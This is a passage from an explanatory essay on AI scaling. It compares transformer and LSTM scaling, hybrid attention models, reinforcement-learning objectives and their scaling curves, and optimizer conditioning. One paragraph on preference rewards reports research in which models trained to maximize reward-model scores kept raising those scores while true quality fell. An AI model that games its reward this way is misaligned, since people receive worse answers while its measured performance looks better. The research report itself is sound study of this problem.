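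These results support Amodei's description of the block, but they don't show how much extra compute it makes necessary, because Kaplan and colleagues compared the networks by parameters rather than compute. The choice of measure can change which design does better. In the same study, transformers that reused their layers did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ordinary ones with equal compute.

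### Architectures that change places

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models to find out whether different architectures improve at the same rate. They compared ten architectures, at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for four of these architectures. The standard transformer has 16 million parameters at the smallest size and 2.9 billion at the largest.

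| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, did slightly better than the transformer at the smallest size and worse at every larger one. The convolutional network was close to the transformer at small sizes but stopped improving much as it grew. Tripling its parameters from the large size to XL hardly changed the loss, and its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 76.8 to 73.3.

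The Performer approximates attention with less computation, and the amount it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its loss fell by about 3% from the base size to the large size, compared with 8% for the standard transformer.

Of the ten architectures, the standard transformer had the best slope, though others beat it at particular sizes. A laboratory that tested new designs only on small models could easily have chosen one that scaled worse. The result also suggests that a good slope is hard to improve on, since skilled researchers had proposed the other designs and none scaled better.

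The slopes are only approximate. Tay and colleagues had at most five sizes of each design in these comparisons, and they trained every design with a recipe close to one for a standard transformer. They also didn't include an LSTM.

### What the newer parts are worth

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions made up that factor, and as part of that work they measured the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

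They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
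| Adam instead of the plain training procedure | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position information | 1.44 |
| A newer formula inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

The rotary method makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, which restores some of the time symmetry of recurrent networks. Its multiplier of 1.44 roughly indicates how much a symmetry helps at this scale. The method is useful, but a laboratory could get the same improvement by using 44% more compute.

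The gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues restored four older components at once, producing something close to the 2017 transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying the components' separate effects. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may work worse than it did in the Model T. Combining the gains reported for each new method would therefore exaggerate progress.

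### How the transformer's advantage grows

The group then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. It tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted the familiar formula, with a lower limit of 1.9:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^b

The slope b was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed six to eight times as much compute as the modern transformer, depending on the version of the paper. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 to 29 times as much. The next table uses the fitted curves to extend the comparison.

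| Compute used to train the transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 times |
| 10²⁰ | 540 times |
| 10²³ | 7,900 times |

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The small difference in slope between the two transformers gives the modern one only a two- to threefold advantage at GPT-3's compute.

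The transformer's advantage over the LSTM accounts for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. At the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the change from LSTMs to transformers trained with the 2020 proportions of model size to data. Their total, which also includes better proportions and several smaller improvements, is 3,360. Because the gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the factor of 352 makes up 72% of the total. An earlier version of the paper estimated totals of 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025. In the 2025 estimate, the change of architecture contributed a factor of 846, which is a similar share (68%) on the same scale.

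Replacing the 2020 proportions with Chinchilla's made the second largest contribution, nearly a factor of 10 in the 2025 estimate. But Gundlach and colleagues calculated that factor with the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had corrected in 2024. With the corrected constants, the factor is about 5. The total gain over the LSTM would stay the same because it comes from the group's own experiments, so the change of architecture would account for the difference, and its share would rise to roughly 74%.

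### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest of these training runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of GPT-3's compute. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, their total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The table's estimate of 7,900 is therefore good evidence for an advantage in the thousands, or perhaps the hundreds, but not for any particular number.

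The LSTM the group chose may have made the gap look too large. It had one layer because a second made results worse at these sizes, but a much larger LSTM might benefit from more layers. Training corrections reached back only 32 tokens, following a recipe from 2017, so the network had little chance to learn to carry information further. The group also left out improvements made to LSTMs after 2018.

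But the passages were only 128 tokens long. Longer ones would probably have favoured the transformer, because LSTMs are worst at using information from far back in the text.

The short passages are also a problem for Amodei's explanation. A token 100 places back is not very distant, yet the transformer still had a large and growing advantage. The LSTM may already have been losing useful information within those 128 tokens, which the 32-token limit would have encouraged. Otherwise, the transformer must have another advantage that he didn't mention.

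Other studies give mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference in how several architectures, including one that combined an LSTM with a transformer, improved with more data. Hestness and colleagues had found no change in slope, but they compared recurrent networks with each other.

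### Which reading survives

The small improvements since 2017 are consistent with the strong reading because they act like fixed multipliers on compute. A laboratory without them could have got the same results by spending a few times more on compute. The transformer changed how quickly performance improves as compute increases, so its advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale, and the strong reading fails at large scale.

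By a rough calculation from the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a modern, well-proportioned transformer trained with GPT-3's compute. That is nearly 400 times the 10²⁵ FLOP that Patel mentions as an estimate for GPT-4. Training the LSTM at 20 tokens per parameter would also take more than 100 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as DCLM-Baseline contains. Even if it needed only a tenth of that compute, it would take about 36 trillion tokens. So Patel's claim that scaled-up LSTMs would not have led to Claude 2 by 2023 looks right.

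It is still unclear whether LSTMs also have a lower performance ceiling. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the limit separately for each architecture, it came out near 1.9 every time. But their test used passages of 128 tokens, so it can't show what an LSTM would miss in a long document. In 2023 Amodei guessed that LSTMs would scale with a different slope but might reach the same limit, and the evidence so far is consistent with that.

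The weak reading fits this case well. Researchers had found the obstacle independently, and the transformer, which removed it, works for speech, images and program code as well as translation. But under this reading, a single method can be worth a factor of thousands, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2026 remark that new methods don't matter very much.

The same evidence supports his emphasis on scale. At the smallest compute budgets in these experiments, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten, which is useful but modest. Most of its value appeared because laboratories kept increasing their compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this can distort measurements of progress. Compared with an LSTM, each larger transformer seems to use a better algorithm than the last, even if nobody has invented anything in between.

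Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this pattern as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress would be ineffective without also limiting compute. A developer with no new ideas could still get more out of an existing method by using it at a larger scale.

### Recurrence comes back

Developers have since put recurrence back into many large models, mainly because full attention requires so much computation for long texts. One approach, linear attention, summarises earlier text in a fixed-size memory, as *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains. State-space models such as Mamba also replace attention with a recurrence, and their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Hybrid models mix these recurrent layers with a few layers of full attention.

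*Physics of Language Models* compares transformers with linear models after adding the same extra layers to both. The linear models could store about 40% more knowledge, but the transformers could handle chains of reasoning two to four times as deep. The linear models failed on deeper chains because small errors built up as they repeatedly compressed and retrieved information, even though they had ample room in their memory. If the same holds for LSTMs, enlarging the memory alone would not have removed their obstruction.

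The study's more realistic test was less conclusive. It trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and many of the differences between architectures were too small to distinguish from chance. Linear models still lagged on tasks that required finding something in the text. All the models failed questions that required two steps of reasoning, even when the text was only 100 tokens long.

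*Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) describes another matched comparison, between a transformer, two linear designs, a hybrid and a new design. Its largest models have 800 million parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens, using less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The comparison includes only two model sizes, which is too few to establish the slope of a scaling trend.

The best evidence for hybrids comes from *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which fits scaling curves to models with different mixtures of linear-attention and full-attention layers. The hybrids consistently reached a lower loss than models with full attention in every layer. Hybrids with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at high compute. Linear attention alone was weaker at retrieval. The paper also introduces two hybrid models, so independent replication would be valuable.

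Several recent model families have this kind of structure. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as models that keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. The other layers are linear or attend only to a limited window.

This fits Amodei's picture of a blocked flow fairly well. A network apparently needs direct access to distant text in some of its layers, but not in most of them. The results also show that poor scaling can be specific to one version of an idea, since the Performer that Tay and colleagues tested used linear attention and scaled badly.

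It is less clear whether hybrids will matter as much as the transformer did. A consistently lower loss could reflect a fixed multiplier rather than a better slope. Even if the slope is the same, developers have a good reason to use hybrids, because a full-attention layer has to store data for every earlier token, while a linear layer's memory stays the same size as the text gets longer.

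## An objective that scales, from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning

The transformer let laboratories put far more compute into next-word prediction but left the objective unchanged. The objective is a separate item on Amodei's list, and in 2026 he told Patel that it must be one that "can scale to the moon". His two examples were next-word prediction and reinforcement learning (RL).

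An objective scales if it keeps supplying a useful signal as compute grows and doesn't require much extra human work to do so. A spelling test fails the first requirement because a model that can spell has nothing more to learn from it. Grading by experts fails the second requirement.

### Where the signal comes from

Next-word prediction meets both requirements well. The text already contains the correct answer, so nobody has to write it, and in 2023 Amodei told Patel that this objective is "there for you". The task also stays difficult for a long time. Completing "two plus two equals" takes arithmetic. In Amodei's other example, Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck takes it away without her seeing. To predict what Mary thinks, a model has to keep track of what she knows.

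In the same conversation he was less enthusiastic about RL. He said it slows you down a bit because you have to design the loss function. He would have turned to it if next-word prediction had failed, and he thought people were "a little bit lucky" that predicting words led to so many other abilities.

The table compares next-word prediction with three objectives used in RL.

| Objective | Source of the signal | Amount of signal | Main limit |
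|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Existing text | One correction per token | Supply of good text |
| Winning a game | The rules | One result per game | Needs a simulator |
| Correct mathematics or code | An answer key or a test program | One mark per answer | Supply of problems of the right difficulty |
| Human preference | People who compare answers | One choice per comparison | Cost and errors of human judgment |

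A model that writes 12,000 tokens to solve a problem gets one score for the whole attempt, whereas predicting the next word in ordinary text of the same length would give it a correction at every token.

Preference ratings are the hardest of these to scale. Laboratories usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores in place of new human ratings. This makes ratings easy to produce in large numbers, but the reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI trained models to maximize the scores of such reward models. Those scores kept rising, but scores on the standard the reward models were supposed to imitate rose at first and then fell, and beyond that point extra compute made the answers worse. Amodei included rewards of this kind in his 2026 description of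 RL, but they fit "scale to the moon" less well than the others.

### Winning at Go and Dota 2

Games provided the clearest evidence for scaling RL when Amodei wrote his essay. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, possibly after he had finished. The system started from random play, and its only reward was for winning. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves this search favoured and the eventual winner, so the system learned from every move as well as from the final result.

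AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games, then beat the strongest earlier version 89 games to 11.

Playing against itself also kept the system's training signal useful, because its opponent improved whenever it did and could still beat it. But the method needs an exact simulator, which is easy to write for Go and impossible for most human work.

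Dota 2 is a harder case. Two teams of five fight over a map that each team can only partly see, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In 2017 an OpenAI program beat professionals at a restricted one-against-one version. OpenAI trained its full system, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 to April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that this took 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, which is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 used.

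OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though the human players abandoned the game in nearly half of those wins. It could play with only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Most of its network was an LSTM, an architecture that scaled badly for text but was good enough to beat the world champions at this game.

Berner and colleagues attribute the result mainly to running existing methods at a much larger scale. That supports Amodei's view, but their objective was much more complicated than "win the game". Each hero got 5 points for a win, lost 1 for dying and earned 0.006 for each unit of gold, with separate rewards for destroying each type of building. The team set these values at the start from its own knowledge of Dota, and it also wrote fixed rules for buying items. Amodei compared building in knowledge by hand like this to assembling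 a snowflake with tweezers.

The team tested how much the extra rewards mattered by running a small experiment that rewarded only winning. On a scale where random play scores 0, this version reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. The simple objective therefore worked, but it needed much more play than training with the extra rewards to reach the same score, and nobody knows whether it would have reached champion level.

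Lessons from training OpenAI Five also greatly reduced the compute needed. OpenAI changed the network, the rewards and the supported parts of the game more than twenty times during training. It then trained a new system from scratch with the final design. The new system used a fifth of the original compute and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

Dota also shows that training length and data work differently in RL than in language modeling. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training a language model on the same text four times works almost as well as training it on new text. In Dota, using each piece of play two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the system from becoming competent. Training on play from a version of the system only about eight updates old also slowed learning considerably. The system had to use compute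 to keep producing new games, so compute and data were hardly separate ingredients.

### Marking answers in mathematics and code

A system that wins at Dota can't do anything else, but language models made it possible to apply a reward that is easy to compute automatically to a system that already had broad knowledge. The Decoder compares the training of OpenAI's o3 to AlphaGo's, because a program can check many answers in mathematics and code as definitively as the rules of Go determine a winner.

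In a typical setup, the model writes 16 answers to a problem and a program scores each one +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose four are right. The average score is −0.5, and subtracting it from each score leaves +1.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns less from a fixed set of problems as it improves, which doesn't happen when a system plays against itself.

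OpenAI's first model trained this way on a large scale was o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that its performance improved consistently with more RL. A chart there plots accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reads it as a rise from about 33% to 66% for 100 times the compute. A later chart, which includes o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% for 10,000 times the compute. In both charts, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

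Amodei was probably thinking of results like these when he told Patel in 2026 that other companies had published log-linear gains on mathematics contests. "Log-linear" means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. He said, without giving figures, that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks, and that it was "the same scaling" as in pretraining.

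The AIME trend can't stay linear for long, because at 16 points per tenfold increase, the next step after 88% would be 104%. Any straight-line trend in scores on a test with a maximum must eventually flatten for the same reason. The model may still improve after that, and a harder test would leave room to measure it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail about its methods. It trained R1-Zero by applying RL with rule-based rewards directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from about 16% to over 70%. The RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

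But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this in the next model, R1. It collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, added a reward for keeping to one language, and trained the model on a selection of reasoning and other material. It then used a second round of RL to make the model helpful and harmless. The simple objective produced the mathematical ability, but people had to design the additional data and rewards that made the model pleasant to use.

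### A curve with a ceiling

Patel put it to Amodei in 2026 that pretraining had well-known public trends over many orders of magnitude, while RL had "no publicly known scaling law". A few months earlier, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had published something close to one. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods, mostly on a model of 8 billion parameters that learned from about 52,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, and fitted the results with this formula:

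R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute, in GPU-hours. R is the share of answers the model gets right after that much training, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. M is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

The next table shows how much of the total gain two runs had made at different points, calculated from the fitted values. The standard run lasted only about 16,000 GPU-hours, so its later values are extrapolations. The run with larger batches, which processed more answers before each correction to the parameters, continued to 100,000 GPU-hours.

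| GPU-hours | Standard run | Run with larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 49% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 79% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 74% |
| 40,000 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 80,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, each doubling of GPU-hours added about a quarter of the second run's total gain. The improvement looks log-linear over that range, but the next two doublings added 16 points and then 7. Amodei's description and the curve with a ceiling can therefore both fit the same run, depending on which part one looks at. Ord also assumes that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle of an S-shaped curve.

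Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, to the larger run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. It wrongly predicted that the model would eventually get every problem right. The S-curve, fitted to the same stretch, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run did level off near there.

The two formulas have the same shape at high compute, but each tenfold increase in RL compute shrinks the remaining distance to the ceiling by a factor of about 50. In pretraining, the same increase removes only about a third of the reducible loss, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. Pass rates and losses aren't directly comparable, but RL on one model and one set of problems clearly approaches its limit much faster, so a laboratory also has to raise the ceiling to keep improving.

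Larger batches raised it from 61% to 64.5%. Allowing answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it by the same amount, and using a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, raised it to 71%. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. This fits Amodei's analogy of a chemical reaction, because extra RL compute soon stops helping if nothing else grows with it.

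### Which methods moved the ceiling

Some technical choices also changed the ceiling. Storing the numbers in the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. The ceiling depended, too, on how training used slightly outdated answers. To save time, one group of processors generates answers while another updates the model, so some answers come from an earlier version. DAPO, a popular method, excludes a token from training if the updated model's probability for it differs too much from the old model's. CISPO limits the weight of such tokens but still uses them in training, and it had a much higher ceiling.

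Most other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers of different lengths and how to rescale the marks, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Letting the processors that generate answers switch to the new model partway through an answer also made training much more efficient, mostly because less hardware stood idle. The effect of choosing which problems to train on is less clear. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time gave a higher ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' test, although they list problem selection among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

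They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. This time the ceilings were all within about two percentage points of each other, roughly as much as identical runs differed. Even going back to DAPO only made training less efficient. The improvements evidently overlap, as normalization and SortaGrad did at Baidu, and a good recipe can do without any one of them.

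This is a problem for the strong reading of Amodei's hypothesis. Several well-known recipes levelled off at lower performance than ScaleRL, and the one modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. More compute would not have fixed them. But ScaleRL contains nothing new, and most of its parts make training more stable or waste less of the training signal. The weak reading predicts this, because instability and wasted signal are general obstacles and the remedies aren't specific to mathematics.

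Patel was still right in an important sense, because Chinchilla's formula predicts the loss for a model of any size, while ScaleRL's curve needs a new fit for each model and set of problems. Khatri and colleagues say the natural next step is a law that covers model size, pretraining compute and RL data. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses a narrower question, how best to scale the compute that RL uses to sample answers. In Khatri and colleagues' 2025 experiments, varying the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 made little difference if the total per batch stayed the same.

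### What the gains cost

The line on the o1 chart for RL training is straight, but it rises slowly. Ord compares it with OpenAI's chart for compute spent while answering, where 100 times as much compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%. The RL training line is half as steep, so the same improvement would need 10,000 times as much compute.

One possible reason is that reasoning models write longer answers as they train. If the length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times as much compute then gives only 10 times as many steps, and a line plotted against compute is half as steep as one plotted against steps.

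Ord then estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took roughly 100 times the pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that getting the same improvement by using more compute while answering would take about 1,000 times as much. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, so he arrives at a factor of 1,000,000.

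The early gains took little extra compute only because RL had used so little to begin with. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. If the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had wondered three years earlier whether a model should get as much RL as pretraining. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

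Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also predicted this limit. It estimated that RL compute could keep growing tenfold every few months for perhaps a year, then slow to the growth rate of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. At that rate, growing another millionfold would take ten years.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, there are few data points, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the cost. The reply also notes that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as an older method's, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3.

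The factor of a million depends heavily on this slope. If better methods made the line twice as steep, the factor would fall to 1,000, and at fourfold growth a year that would take five years instead of ten. Ord's calculation is a good reason to doubt that RL gains will keep taking as little compute as they did in 2024 and 2025, but the million is too sensitive to the slope to use as a forecast. The calculation also treats methods as fixed, although ScaleRL suggests that they matter a great deal in RL.

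ScaleRL's advantage has a limit, however, because it came on a curve that levels off. A laboratory that improves twice as fast along that curve also reaches the plateau sooner.

### New abilities or better odds

A more basic objection is that RL may only bring out what pretraining has already put into the model. Yue and colleagues argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with RL did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more problems when given a large number of attempts.

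Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once. RL might raise the chance on each attempt to 60%, which would be very useful, but by this test the model could already solve the problem before RL.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of reasoning seen in the RL models' answers, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as RL went on. Six RL methods gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, added new patterns of reasoning.

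If this is right, the pretrained model largely determines the highest performance RL can reach. Scout's higher ceiling is consistent with that, though Scout could also be better at learning from RL. Amodei's two scalable objectives would then be far from equal, because next-word prediction would create abilities and RL would make them reliable.

It is hard to decide when a model already has an ability. An untrained Go network gives every legal move some probability, so every game that AlphaGo Zero later played was possible from the start, but its training clearly added something. An ability should count as present if the original model would succeed within a number of attempts that someone could actually make. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts would count, but solving it once in a trillion would not.

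Longer or better organised training may also give a different answer. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that used 16,000 GPU-hours of RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks. It reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, which means presenting problems in a planned order. This could help because a model that fails all 16 attempts at a hard problem learns nothing from it, but practice on easier problems may raise its chances until one of the 16 succeeds.

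Epoch AI adds that scaling RL has enabled models to complete tasks that earlier ones couldn't, however much compute they used while answering. Its examples are many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures how long a piece of work AI systems can do on their own. These tasks can take many steps, so a small chance of error at each step makes success by luck very unlikely. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will finish about once in five billion attempts. At 99%, it would finish more than a third of the time. RL that only improves the odds on single steps can therefore produce what is in practice a new ability.

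So Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about short mathematics and programming problems under the RL methods of early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the long tasks that laboratories have since focused on.

### From checkable tasks to everything else

Most valuable work has no set of correct answers to check against, and Amodei told Patel in 2026 that such work was his one bit of fundamental uncertainty about the next ten years. He was very confident about coding and other tasks that a program can check. His examples of harder cases were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

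He still expected RL to reach them, because it seemed to be repeating the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when models began to generalise after OpenAI trained them on a wider range of text. Labs had started RL with mathematics contests, then added code, and were now adding many other tasks. He said labs weren't trying to teach every skill separately, just as nobody tries to show a model every possible sentence. He also said Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't.

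Patel doubted this. He found it odd to put so much emphasis on whether a task can be checked if the models generalise so well, since people get better at tasks that can be checked and at tasks that can't. He also asked why companies build separate practice environments for programs such as Slack if a model that learns on the job is close. He paraphrased Sutton as objecting that something with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom-made environments to learn to use Excel.

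Amodei's answer about the environments is reasonable. GPT-2's training text also contained millions of particular documents, and OpenAI had no special interest in those documents. Building many environments is compatible with expecting generalisation, and may be the way to get it. Amodei conceded that generalisation might remain incomplete, with models doing every task that can be checked but only some of the rest.

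But the analogy with GPT-2 is imperfect. GPT-2 trained directly on novels, plans and scientific arguments because a broad collection of web pages includes them. A collection of checkable tasks, however broad, excludes the tasks that nobody can check, so success on those has to come from transfer or from a different reward, such as human preference.

The published experiments provide little evidence of how strong that transfer is. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, and it improved at both along predictable curves, but a program can check answers in both subjects. They also found that larger batches, longer answers and larger models improved results on tests outside the training collection, but those tests were also in mathematics. DeepSeek's work suggests that transfer can be weak, since rewarding R1-Zero for correct answers didn't make its reasoning readable.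 However, R1-Zero is only one model from early 2025, and it was trained on a narrow range of tasks, while Amodei's argument depends on training on a broad range.

A laboratory could test the claim by training several copies of one model, each on a wider range of checkable tasks than the last, with the same total RL compute and no preference ratings. Experts would score the research plans and stories each copy wrote, without knowing which copy wrote them. If Amodei is right, the scores should rise with the breadth of the training. If they rose only when the laboratory added compute or human preference ratings, the comparison with GPT-2 would be wrong.

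## Conditioning and numerical stability in large training runs

Storing the numbers in the last layer more precisely was one of the changes that most improved Khatri and colleagues' RL runs, though it didn't involve the reward. Numerical problems like this fall under normalization and conditioning, the least familiar items on Amodei's list. Even with plenty of data and compute and a good objective, a laboratory can get a poor model if its corrections to the parameters are too large in some directions and too small in others.

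### The condition number

Take a loss with only two parameters, where x and y are their distances from the best values:

loss = ½(a x² + b y²)

The curvatures a and b set how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves each parameter downhill by the slope times a step size η. Each step therefore multiplies the error in x by 1 − ηa and the error in y by 1 − ηb. The condition number k is the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

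Suppose a is 10 and b is 1, so k = 10. A step size of 0.1 removes the error in x at once but leaves 90% of the error in y. A larger step size helps y, but above 0.2 each correction to x overshoots by more than the original error, and x gets steadily worse. The best compromise is 2/(a + b), or about 0.18, which leaves 82% of both errors. In general, the share of the error left after each step, at the best fixed step size, is:

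(k − 1)/(k + 1)

| Condition number k | Error left after each step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 12 |
| 100 | 98% | About 115 |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | About 11,500 |

The choice of units alone can cause a bad condition number. Suppose the flat-price formula uses floor area, which typically differs from the average by 20 square metres, and distance to the station, which typically differs by 1,000 metres. With squared errors, curvature grows with the square of an input's spread, so k is (1,000/20)², or 2,500, and a tenfold reduction takes nearly 2,900 steps. Dividing each input by its typical spread brings k down to 1, as long as area and distance are unrelated. Training then takes a single step, with the same data and a formula that can express the same relationships as before.

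A real network has billions of directions whose curvatures change during training, so nobody can calculate its training time this way. But the steepest directions still limit the step size, which makes progress along the flattest ones slow.

### Adam, normalization and residual connections

Adam reduces the problem by giving each parameter its own step size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give this rule for AdamW, long the standard version for language models:

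new w = w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay.

If the slope stays at 1,000 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, gradient descent moves the first parameter 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each slope by its typical size, so it moves both parameters by about the learning rate, η. This is why Amodei used Adam as his example of good conditioning.

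Adam's separate step sizes don't help much when a flat direction is diagonal, meaning that it involves several parameters at once. For example, larger apartments usually have more rooms, so in a formula that uses both area and number of rooms, raising one parameter and lowering the other has little effect on the loss.

Depth can also make signals too large or too small, because the effects of the layers multiply. If each layer makes its signals 10% larger, 60 layers make them about 300 times larger, and if each makes them 10% smaller, less than 0.2% remains. Normalization layers bring the signals back to a standard size along the way, as batch normalization did in Baidu's speech networks.

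Residual connections add a layer's input to its output:

output = x + F(x)

F is what the layer computes. The DeepSeek paper *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lets the signal from an early layer reach a much later one unchanged. Corrections can travel back by the same route.

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections in 2015 after finding that a 56-layer image network without them had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. The deeper network had enough capacity to match the shallower one, since it could have copied those 20 layers and used the remaining 36 to pass the signal on unchanged. The training procedure must therefore have failed to find a good solution.

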